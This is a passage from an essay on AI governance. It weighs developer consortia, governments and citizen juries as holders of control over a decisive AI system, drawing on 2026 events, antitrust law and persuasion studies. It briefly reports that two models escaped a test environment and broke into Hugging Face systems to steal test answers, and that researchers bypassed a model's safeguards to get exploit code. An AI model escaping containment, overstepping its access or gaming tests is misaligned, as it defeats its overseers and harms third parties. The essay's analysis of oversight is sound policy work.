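Project Glasswing is the nearest existing case of a developer drawing up a roster. In 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model to the public immediately, because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. Through Glasswing, the company gave chosen partners access so they could find and repair flaws before attackers exploited them.

Anthropic could draw up this list quickly because it didn't have to negotiate membership with anyone. The partners received access to Mythos and could decide what to ask it to do, within Anthropic's rules. But they had no vote on who else could use it, or on whether Anthropic should release it or train a more capable successor.

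Access can still be extremely valuable. For example, a bank is much safer if it can repair its software a month before criminals get a similar model. But a partner that depends on access has a reason to stay on good terms with the company that grants it, so adding users may increase the developer's power. Partners on a list like Glasswing's would share control only if Anthropic gave them a say that it couldn't take back when they disagreed with it.

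### Judges in their own cause

The companies in a consortium would rule on projects that could make them enormously rich. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises this objection to Amodei's plan. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere, but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way.

Amodei's main safeguard is to have outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, as supervisors sometimes do in banks. Karpf replies that banks put up with their supervisors because the government requires it. He also thinks that evaluators who earned a fifth as much as the company's engineers would eventually apply for jobs there.

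To address some of these problems, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November 2026 that four organisations would assess its work from the inside, with rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. This should make it harder to hide bad news, but it doesn't give the assessors control, since they can criticise a training run but can't stop it.

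The developers' own statements also count against giving them sole control. In his principles, Altman calls for key decisions about AI to be made through democratic processes, not by AI labs alone. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* opposes letting any one company or oligopoly control the economy or the basic architecture of society. A consortium in sole charge of a decisive system would be an oligopoly with that kind of power.

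The objection is weaker when a company is only stopping itself, because cancelling its own training run usually loses it money and there is little reason to suspect it of ruling in its own favour. Suspicion is more reasonable when a consortium approves a run, turns away a new competitor or decides how to use a finished system. A common limit can also be self-serving. If the leading company has already passed the limit and may keep its model, the limit holds back only the companies behind it, so someone other than the leader should set it.

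## Whether developers could keep that authority

A consortium could keep control of a decisive system only if governments let it. In June 2026 the US government overruled a leading developer within hours, ten days after ruling out any compulsory licence for AI models.

### The order against Fable and Mythos

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that invited developers to volunteer their most advanced models for government testing before release. A week later Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing.

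The government then learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards, getting the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials asked Anthropic to pause the release but failed to persuade it. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reported that this was the first export control aimed at specific AI models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

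Anthropic obeyed the directive but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), arguing that the bypass was narrow, that other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt almost all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in statute and based on technical facts. The government's letter had given no details of the security concern.

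OpenAI came under similar pressure over its next model, GPT-5.6. The government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release, but had not expected to launch with only about 20 partners and government approval of each customer. OpenAI complied but argued that such a process should not become the "long-term default".

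Both restrictions were short-lived. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos for a group of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised the government early access to important new models, staff to help with testing, and a large allocation of computing power. A week later, OpenAI announced that it would release GPT-5.6 publicly on 9 July. A White House official denied that the administration had approved the launch, telling Axios for a second *Scoop* (2026) that "No such permission is required or granted".

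The government evidently had the final say over who could use these models. It stopped one product with a single letter, and OpenAI complied with a request, presumably knowing that a letter could follow. Yet officially the companies still decided when and how widely to release their models. A consortium could likewise have the formal right to release a system but be unable in practice to do so against Washington's wishes.

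The episode is much weaker evidence about training and internal use. The order left the weights with Anthropic and did not forbid its American staff from building a successor, and a decisive system might do most of its work before its release to customers. Stopping a release is also easier than making a company's engineers run a system for purposes they oppose. Anthropic had good reasons to comply, because it had customers, federal contracts and a stock market listing to protect. A company whose system could overpower the state would have fewer reasons to comply. Washington also could not have imposed the same order on a developer in China.

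### Agreeing with competitors to stop

Companies that agreed to slow down together could also be taken to court under the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, which forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But some agreements, such as those to limit output, are illegal per se, which means a court condemns them without considering the justification. If all the bakers in a town agree to bake half as much bread, the price rises whatever their reason for agreeing.

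A joint pause in AI development looks a lot like the bakers' agreement, because competitors would promise each other not to develop or sell certain products. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, applies the law to a scheme from Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would stop work on similar models until they had dealt with the danger. How much legal risk the companies ran would depend on how firmly they committed themselves:

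| Design | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low | There is no agreement between competitors |
| Each company has a separate contract with a shared auditor, who triggers pauses | Intermediate | One company's failed test still restricts the others' output |
| The companies sign a pausing agreement | High | A court may treat it as illegal per se |

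A company that pauses alone takes the least legal risk, but this is also the least useful option because the company may fall behind. Written commitments, inspections and penalties would make a joint pause more credible, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

A safety defense might not help the companies. In 1978 an engineers' association told the US Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside any transaction. But the companies would have to risk years of litigation to find out, and plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. State attorneys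 general could sue even if the federal government approved of the pause.

A September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) urged AI companies to immediately negotiate a joint framework for pacing development, because progress was likely to outrun government. If the companies did so, New York's own attorney general could still take them to court. Felstead (2026) writes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that even OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and assist it might break antitrust law once the two sides had agreed on terms.

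Felstead suggests that Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to cover temporary pauses that respond to a specific danger. The Act puts joint research under the rule of reason and limits plaintiffs to their actual losses instead of triple damages, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Alternatively, Felstead suggests, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could replace the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024.

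The cleanest remedy would be a law requiring developers to stop at defined levels of capability, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead doubts that Congress will pass one soon. Such a law would also let Congress, rather than the companies, decide when to pause. The other remedies would leave more of the decision to the companies, but the government could usually revoke any exemption it granted them.

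### The case against Project Glasswing

Competition law can also apply when companies share information or technology. In an article for ProMarket, Madhavi Singh argues that Project Glasswing could be an illegal cartel, because more than 40 companies exchange technical information and use Mythos before their competitors can. Google can secure its browser while smaller competitors wait, and CrowdStrike gains an advantage over security companies outside the group. Singh wants the partners to ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it intends to challenge a plan. The review could limit what the partners share and how long their exclusive access lasts. It need not take long, since the department reviewed medical suppliers' plans quickly during the Covid pandemic.

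The best reply is that Anthropic appears to have chosen the partners itself. A company acting alone is usually free to pick its customers, whereas a boycott requires several companies to agree to exclude someone. Felstead also notes that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats and defences for security purposes. The exemption should cover much of what the partners need to tell each other. It would not obviously cover a partner that used Mythos to improve unrelated products, so Singh's proposal for a review still makes sense.

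The reply would be much weaker for a consortium whose members voted on who could use a decisive system, because they would be competitors deciding together whom to exclude. Anthropic's partners are in a stronger legal position partly because they have no such vote.

### Who would turn Anthropic's key

A treaty might give a key to Anthropic, but some person or group inside the company would have to decide when to use it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors may weigh a public mission against shareholders' interests. In explaining why it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic notes that this legal form does not make directors accountable to the public. The trust has five seats, and the trustees choose their own successors.

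In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes two special shares in the filing. One lets the trust elect a majority of the board. The other belongs to a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders and carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else, including the election of the remaining directors. Public shareholders get the other 49.9 percent, however many shares they buy. The co-founders' share loses its power once fewer than three of them have remained in their company for 90 days. If most of them can't agree on how to vote it, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes.

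The co-founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares, together roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. If they did, they would own about 2 percent of the company and still control just over half of these votes. Their control protects Anthropic from investors who want it to take more risks for profit, but it also prevents outside investors from removing reckless co-founders.

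The trust elects a majority of the board, four of the seven directors, and the co-founders elect the other three. But for one of the trust's four seats, the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice and put the matter to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). It can do the same if the trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on the committee, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports. Without that seat, the trust and the co-founders would have three directors each. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the co-founders can overrule the trust if employees support them, and expects the co-founders to largely run the company until enough of them leave.

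When Anthropic filed, one of the trust's four board seats was empty, leaving it with only three of the six occupied seats. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie under the rules in force before the listing. The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot easily judge how secure the trust's powers are.

Once the shares are on sale, Anthropic's seven co-founders and four current trustees will choose its directors. They may be conscientious, and the trustees include a former chair of the Federal Reserve and the head of a national security think tank. But the public didn't elect them to these roles, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks better suited to ordinary corporate governance than to AI safety. In an emergency, the chief executive might have to decide, because a board may take days to meet and understand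 the problem. Other key holders would need to know in advance whether the chief executive could turn the key alone.

### Who would turn OpenAI's key

OpenAI also became a public benefit corporation, in October 2025. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and the Foundation's safety committee can halt a release. Formally, this is simpler than Anthropic's arrangement, since one body chooses the whole board and no founders' share competes with it. But when the new structure began, almost the same people, including Altman, sat on both boards, so the Foundation was not much of an outside check.

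OpenAI's earlier structure also gave a non-profit board formal control. When that board fired Altman in November 2023, nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. The directors could legally remove the chief executive but could not keep the company together afterwards. Anthropic's employee vote at least gives staff a defined role, whereas OpenAI's employees prevailed by threatening to quit.

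Suppliers can also have influence without a vote. Britain's competition authority found that Microsoft, as an investor in OpenAI and its exclusive supplier of computing power, had a high degree of influence over its commercial policy, but that this fell short of control. Microsoft has since given up its special rights to supply computing power and disclosed a stake of about 27 percent, according to *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* (Vaithyanathan, 2026). Amazon holds non-voting shares in Anthropic, yet its researchers' findings led to the June order. Separate keys for OpenAI and Anthropic might therefore be less independent than they looked if the same few companies supplied both developers with money and computers.

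### Employees who asked for help from the state

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, and senior researchers at Meta and Google DeepMind (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

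OpenAI had recently disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. But the signatories of the letter that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wanted the option to do so later, and wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

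The statement counts against giving developers sole authority, because some of the people who would run a consortium think they need a government to make a slowdown work. It is less clear how much authority they would give up. The signatories did not say who should decide when to slow down, and their employers disagree on the simpler question of whether the government should be able to stop a release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's plan for a federal law would require the government to evaluate models before release but would not let the evaluator block them, whereas Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse a release.

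### A company's veto over its government

Even if developers can't keep sole authority, they could hold keys alongside states. A government that controlled a decisive system alone could use it against its own citizens or other countries, and a company with a veto might refuse to take part.

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon responded by designating the company a "supply-chain risk" (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). On 27 August a federal court ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). So a company can refuse its government and survive, at least where courts are independent and the government obeys them.

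One company's refusal doesn't achieve much if the government can buy a similar model from a competitor. All the leading companies could refuse together, but competition law might again prevent this. In 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled against a boycott by lawyers in Washington, DC, who refused to defend poor clients until the city raised their fees. AI companies refusing on moral grounds would have a better case, since they wouldn't be asking for more money, but their lawyers would probably still worry about the legal risk. A law that gave each company an explicit right to refuse certain uses would protect them better than an informal pact.

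A company's veto would matter more if it had the only decisive system, because the government could not turn to another supplier. The government would also have much more reason to seize that system. Some of the company's protection now comes from its engineers, whom soldiers would still need after taking over a data centre. By June 2026, Anthropic's models were already writing most of the code added to its codebase, and a decisive system could probably do the engineers' work too. Once it could, the company's refusal would stop a government only if the hardware needed the company's key to run.

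## Control by citizens

Officials and company owners stand to gain most from misusing a decisive AI system. A minister who helps a president seize control can expect a place in the new regime, and a founder might end up owning much of the economy. Citizen representation would instead give keys to the public, or to people chosen by election or lot.

Citizen control would give a say to people whose governments don't represent them. The V-Dem Institute estimates that more than 70 percent of the world's population lived in autocracies in 2024. Giving keys to autocratic governments could make those governments impossible to remove.

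The political theorist Hélène Landemore is a leading advocate of sortition, which means choosing representatives by lottery, usually so that they mirror the population. She argues in *Open Democracy* (2020) that elections favour ambitious and well-connected people, whereas a lottery gives everyone the same chance of holding power.

In 2016 Sam Altman told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI was looking for a way to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board, according to The New Atlantis' *Sam Altman Doesn’t Want To Be Your AI King*. No one has been elected to OpenAI's board in this way. By 2023 he was instead proposing that representatives of major governments and trusted international institutions write a governing document for AI developers to follow. In August 2026 he was still warning that a handful of companies or people might control AI, and said that the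 right approach was for people to "deeply control the future", as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*.

### Electing a board

If a world electorate chose a board of 100 from constituencies of equal size, each member would represent about 82 million people. The largest election so far, India's in 2024, took six weeks and drew about 640 million voters. The world has roughly six times as many adults as India has registered voters. Many of those adults live under governments that don't allow free national elections and would have little reason to allow one for the board.

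In 2000 ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, let internet users worldwide register online and elect five of its directors, one for each region of the world. About 34,000 people voted, roughly one in 10,000 of those then online. With a turnout that small, an organised group can easily win a seat. ICANN dropped these elections in its 2002 reforms.

An election for control of a decisive AI system would attract a lot of attention, so turnout might not be low. But candidates would need money and publicity to reach 82 million people, and governments, parties and AI companies are the most likely to provide both. The main advantage of an election over a lottery is that voters can remove a representative who does badly.

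### A lottery of the world

Nobody has a list of the world's adults, so the organisers of a global lottery have to draw places before they draw people. The Global Assembly of 2021, which discussed the climate crisis, picked 100 points on the map at random, giving densely populated areas a better chance. Local organisations recruited a few people near each point. A second draw chose 100 of these recruits to roughly match the world's population on characteristics such as sex, age and education.

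The table shows what a purely random draw from the world's population would produce:

| Country | Average seats out of 100 | Chance of no seat | Average seats out of 1,000 | Chance of no seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 17.8 | Under 0.1% | 178 | Under 0.1% |
| China | 17.2 | Under 0.1% | 172 | Under 0.1% |
| United States | 4.2 | 1% | 42 | Under 0.1% |
| Nigeria | 2.9 | 5% | 29 | Under 0.1% |
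| Britain | 0.8 | 43% | 8 | Under 0.1% |
| New Zealand | 0.06 | 94% | 0.6 | 53% |
| Tuvalu | 0.0001 | Over 99.9% | 0.001 | 99.9% |

If 100 seats were filled by lottery from the world's population, only about 20 countries would average at least one seat. The nine founding countries in MacAskill's plan would average nine seats in total. Limiting the draw to adults would, on average, give fewer seats to Nigeria, where about half the population is under 18, and more to ageing countries.

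A group chosen by lottery may also differ from the population by chance, which is called sampling error. If the world is evenly split on a question, the margin of error for a random sample of *n* people is 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*), meaning that about 95 percent of samples will fall within that distance of the true figure. The margin is about 10 percentage points for 100 people and 3 for 1,000. If 55 percent of the world's people would support a proposal, a 100-person assembly would fail to give it a majority about 18 percent of the time, and a 1,000-person assembly less than 0.1 percent of the time.

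These figures assume that everyone who wins a place accepts it. When the organisers of Britain's climate assembly wrote to 30,000 households in 2019, only about 6 percent said they were interested. People who will give up several weekends to discuss policy may differ from their neighbours in ways that neither quotas for age and education nor a larger assembly would correct.

### A jury that must consent

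Unlike most citizens' assemblies, which write recommendations and disband, a standing jury would remain in office and hold a key to the system. The founding treaty would list the acts that needed the jury's consent, such as releasing the weights or using the system against a country, and the operators could not go ahead until enough jurors had voted in favour. The jurors would only accept or refuse what someone else proposed, so they wouldn't need to draft policy.

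The German-speaking region of Belgium has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019. A lottery picks its 24 members, who serve for 18 months, and a third of them leave every six months, so experienced members are always there to help new ones. The council chooses topics for other citizens' assemblies but has no veto, and the regional parliament may reject those assemblies' recommendations if it explains why. Trial juries are better evidence that ordinary people can hold a veto, since in several countries the state can't imprison a defendant who contests a serious charge unless a jury convicts.

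A jury's size matters a lot if the threshold is high. Suppose releasing the weights requires the approval of two thirds of the jury, and 60 percent of the world's people support it. A randomly drawn jury of 100 would approve the release about 9 percent of the time, and a jury of 1,000 almost never would. If the proposers could try again with a new jury of 100 each time, they would have about a 62 percent chance of success within ten attempts. The rules would therefore need to limit how often anyone could propose an irreversible action.

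### A vote of everyone

A referendum has no sampling error and no representatives to bribe. But voters can't amend the proposal, so whoever writes it has a lot of power.

In 2009 Facebook gave its users a vote of this kind and promised to treat the result as binding if at least 30 percent of active users took part. In 2012 it held a vote on new policies that would, among other things, end the voting system. About 670,000 people voted, and 88 percent of them objected. But Facebook had about a billion users, so the result needed some 300 million votes to be binding, and the company adopted the policies. Whoever sets the turnout rule can evidently promise a binding vote and still make a binding result very unlikely.

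A worldwide referendum would take months to organise, so it would be more useful for deciding whether anyone may build a decisive system than for approving each use of one.

### Assemblies without a key

No global citizens' assembly has yet had power over a decision. The 100 members of the 2021 Global Assembly came from 49 countries and spent 68 hours in online meetings between October and December. They presented a declaration at that year's UN climate summit, but the negotiators there did not have to act on it.

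A later global assembly, on climate and food, had just finished its transnational sessions in March 2026, according to Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026). It combined a central assembly with local ones that communities organised themselves. According to Bürgerrat's *Climate and food from a global perspective*, the organisers wanted the results to "send a clear signal" to people and institutions, a much weaker aim than requiring anyone's consent.

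Meta, working with researchers at Stanford, has run some of the largest deliberations about technology. More than 6,000 people in 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality in 2022, and about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed AI chatbots in 2023. Participants answered the same survey before and after meeting in small groups and questioning experts, so the researchers could see how participants' opinions had changed. Meta chose the topics and treated the results as advice.

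National and local assemblies on AI have been smaller. In November 2025, 40 citizens in French-speaking Switzerland produced 20 proposals, alongside a survey of 734 residents, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). When an assembly in Scotland discussed health data, its recommendations included a public benefit requirement for private companies, according to Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*.

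Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for public participation in decisions about data, has tried to bring this kind of deliberation into global AI policy. The Living Library's *Global citizen deliberation on artificial intelligence* summarises the group's five options for doing so, one of which is an independent global assembly. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) describes another, in which regional panels would meet before an AI summit and send public delegates to it. In March 2026 campaigners were planning a paper on a citizens' track for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI. The first Dialogue, in Geneva that July, drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 stakeholder organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. These participants represented institutions, so they were not a random sample of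 the public.

### A public constitution for an AI model

The public has had a more direct effect on one experimental model. Anthropic trains its models partly by having them judge possible answers against a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked members of the public to write one.

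The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start the discussion. Each participant had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one. Participants cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything offensive or irrelevant.

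The researchers chose statements by how much support they had in each of two groups, not by overall popularity. Software sorted participants into the groups according to how they voted, then multiplied the share of one group that agreed with a statement by the share of the other that did. A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to get onto the list. For example, if the larger group has 65 percent of the participants, and 95 percent of that group and 60 percent of the smaller group agree with a statement, it fails with a score of 0.57 despite having 83 percent support overall.

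This partly answers a worry in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule, because it protects a minority large enough to form one of the two groups. But a religious community with 2 percent of the population would barely affect either group's score.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's by about half, but put more emphasis on objectivity and on being accessible to people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test, and did about equally well in mathematics and language.

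So public input can change a model's behaviour without making it less capable. But Anthropic kept control, because it decided what to do with the result and could train its next model without asking the participants. It later added one principle from the research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy helped it rewrite the constitution in 2026, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*.

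### Secrets and technical questions

A jury deciding whether to release or use a decisive system might need to know its weaknesses, or a rival's military plans. If each juror independently had a 1 percent chance of leaking a secret, the chance of at least one leak would be 11 percent with 12 jurors and 63 percent with 100. American federal courts already take some of this risk, since jurors in spying trials can hear classified evidence without security clearances. But those juries are small and made up of American citizens, while a global jury would include citizens of the countries the operators most wanted to keep the secret from.

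A small panel of jurors could inspect the evidence and report to the rest, who would have to trust the panel. The operators could also prepare a summary with the dangerous details removed, but they could leave out embarrassing facts too.

Some of the jurors' questions would be about values, such as whether a benefit justifies a risk to other countries, and an engineer has no special authority on those. But the jurors would also have to judge technical questions of fact, such as whether a system's safeguards will work. Landemore has argued that a large, inclusive group can solve problems better than a smaller group of experts because its members have varied perspectives. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* that other research suggests the advantage of diversity shrinks as problems become broader and more complex.

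In a simple model where jurors judge independently, a larger jury is more reliable only if each juror is more likely to be right than wrong. If each of 100 jurors has a 55 percent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, there is an 82 percent chance that more than half of them are right. With 1,000 jurors, the chance is over 99.9 percent. But if each juror has only a 45 percent chance of being right, the chance that most of 100 jurors are right falls to about 13 percent, and a larger jury does even worse. Jurors who hear the same witnesses also aren't independent, so one persuasive mistake could mislead most of them. Training and good evidence would probably matter more than adding jurors.

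The American experiment gives some reason to worry about citizens' competence. In their pilots, Huang and colleagues had trouble with participants who knew nothing about generative AI, even after trying to teach them, and eventually screened them out. A global jury that did the same would exclude many of the people it was supposed to represent.

Anthis and colleagues tested a way around both problems. An AI agent interviews each person, then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. The agents could handle technical subjects and information that a company would not show the public. The 746 people who tried this preferred it to giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone, but most would rather have taken part in the discussion themselves.

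Some agents had more influence than others. In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions about how to divide a budget, people got closer to the result they wanted if they told their agents to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents that ran on Anthropic's Claude had more influence than those that ran on models from the four other companies. A jury of agents could therefore shift power to the companies that supplied them, which is what citizen representation is meant to avoid.

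### Choosing the questions and the witnesses

A jury can only choose from the options it is given. If the operators ask whether to use the system this week or next week, the jurors cannot vote on whether to use it at all. In the American experiment, Huang and colleagues chose the opening statements, decided which contributions were relevant and set the cut-off for the final list. They doubt that the opening statements made much difference, since participants voted on 275 statements, and they published their data and reasons so that others could check. But they rejected the statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because a constitution could not give the model the means to do so. For a decisive system, a participant might reasonably reply that the builders should change the system so that it can.

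Some of this power could go to the citizens. A separate group of jurors could set the agenda, as the Belgian council does, so that the people who vote don't depend on the operators for their questions. The rules could also let opponents of a proposal call their own witnesses and cross-examine the other side's. The hardest part would be finding witnesses who understood the system and didn't work for its developer, and the founders would have to pay for such people long before the first vote.

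### Jurors with a government at home

A government could threaten a juror's family or refuse to let the juror leave the country. If jurors mirrored the world's population, about 70% would come from autocracies. If autocratic governments could dictate their jurors' votes, they would control more than two thirds of the jury. That would be worse than a council of states in which democracies have vetoes.

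Real autocracies disagree on many issues, so their jurors would not vote as a single bloc. A secret ballot would make it hard for a government to know whether a juror had obeyed it. The organisers could also conceal jurors' names until their service ended, and house jurors and their immediate families abroad until then. But secrecy makes it harder for the public to check that the lottery was honest, and a juror who plans to go home will still think about what their government might do afterwards. If a government jailed one former juror after an unwelcome result, it could frighten many later jurors.

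These protections would work better for a jury of 100 than for a jury of 1,000, though the larger jury would otherwise be preferable because its sampling error is smaller. In a referendum, a government can't threaten a billion voters individually, but it may be able to falsify the count.

### Persuading jurors and voters

AI systems are now better than expert humans at changing people's minds in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed British policy proposals with an AI or a human, without being told which. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The AI moved their ratings 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. In a separate test, AI was more than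 three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to charity.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited its messages to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

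AI persuasion could easily decide a jury's vote. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the type of persuader. Suppose 45 of 100 jurors favour releasing a model and 55 oppose it. At those rates, human advocates would raise support to between 58 and 64, and the AI to about 71, enough for a two-thirds majority. This assumes that jurors hear only the case for release, which is a good reason to have someone argue against it.

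An experiment from November 2026 found that covert persuasion had a much smaller effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One version quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks it had shifted opinion by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force people into a political argument.

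This is fairly reassuring about a referendum, though a 1-point shift could still decide a close one. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) similarly argues that there is no evidence of AI persuading people outside studies on the scale that the experiments would suggest. The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

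It is less reassuring about a jury, because jurors have to listen. Their experience would be closer to the single open conversation than to the eight weeks of casual use, and they would vote before the effect had time to fade. Manipulators would also have only 100 or 1,000 people to study and target, instead of billions.

A jury can, however, control how it receives arguments. It could give each side the same time and limit AI advocates to human speed, which removed their advantage over the debaters. It could also require AI advocates to disclose their aims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive on all 60 British policy issues tested. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people who saw manipulative tactics pointed out during the conversation moved 3.3 points towards the belief the AI was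 promoting, compared with 15.3 points for people who didn't.

Rules requiring accuracy would also help. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that AI could talk Americans into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. Instructing it to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting them, and later corrections reversed the damage.

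However, the jury would need someone to enforce these rules, and the AI being judged might be far more capable than any model in these experiments. If the operators let that system brief the jurors or check facts for them, it could influence the vote on its own release. Human witnesses and older, weaker models would be safer sources, even if they explained the system less well.

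## Which roster would have the right to decide

An AI system that could talk jurors into approving its own release might also persuade billions of people that its controllers deserved to rule, but that belief would not give the controllers the right to decide for anyone. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) define legitimacy in the moral sense as the right to rule, and legitimacy in the sociological sense as widespread belief in that right.

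The right to rule matters most to people who lose a vote, because it gives them a reason to respect a decision they think is wrong. An institution can have this right without being fully just. Buchanan and Keohane argue that we can't wait for a perfectly just institution, because people disagree too much about justice, and that progress towards justice needs institutions that work. So MacAskill can call his nine-country roster unjust and still defend it without contradicting himself, provided it meets some lower standard. That standard is higher for a roster that stops other people's projects than for one that only restrains its own members, and higher still for one that uses a decisive system on outsiders.

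### The consent of states

On a traditional view of international law, an institution has authority because states agreed to create it. A body created by a treaty that all 193 UN members signed would pass this test. A great-power club or a nine-country coalition would have authority only over its own members, and a developer consortium would have none until states granted it some. A citizens' jury would pass if states founded it by treaty, even if no government officials sat on it.

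Buchanan and Keohane object that many states are undemocratic and abuse their own citizens, so these states have no legitimate authority to pass on. Requiring every state's consent would also let a tyranny veto a valuable institution. One defence of the requirement is that it protects weak states, but Buchanan and Keohane think strong states threaten weak ones more when acting outside institutions than within them. That is plausible for trade, but much less so for a body with a decisive AI system, which could threaten weak countries more than any single state does now.

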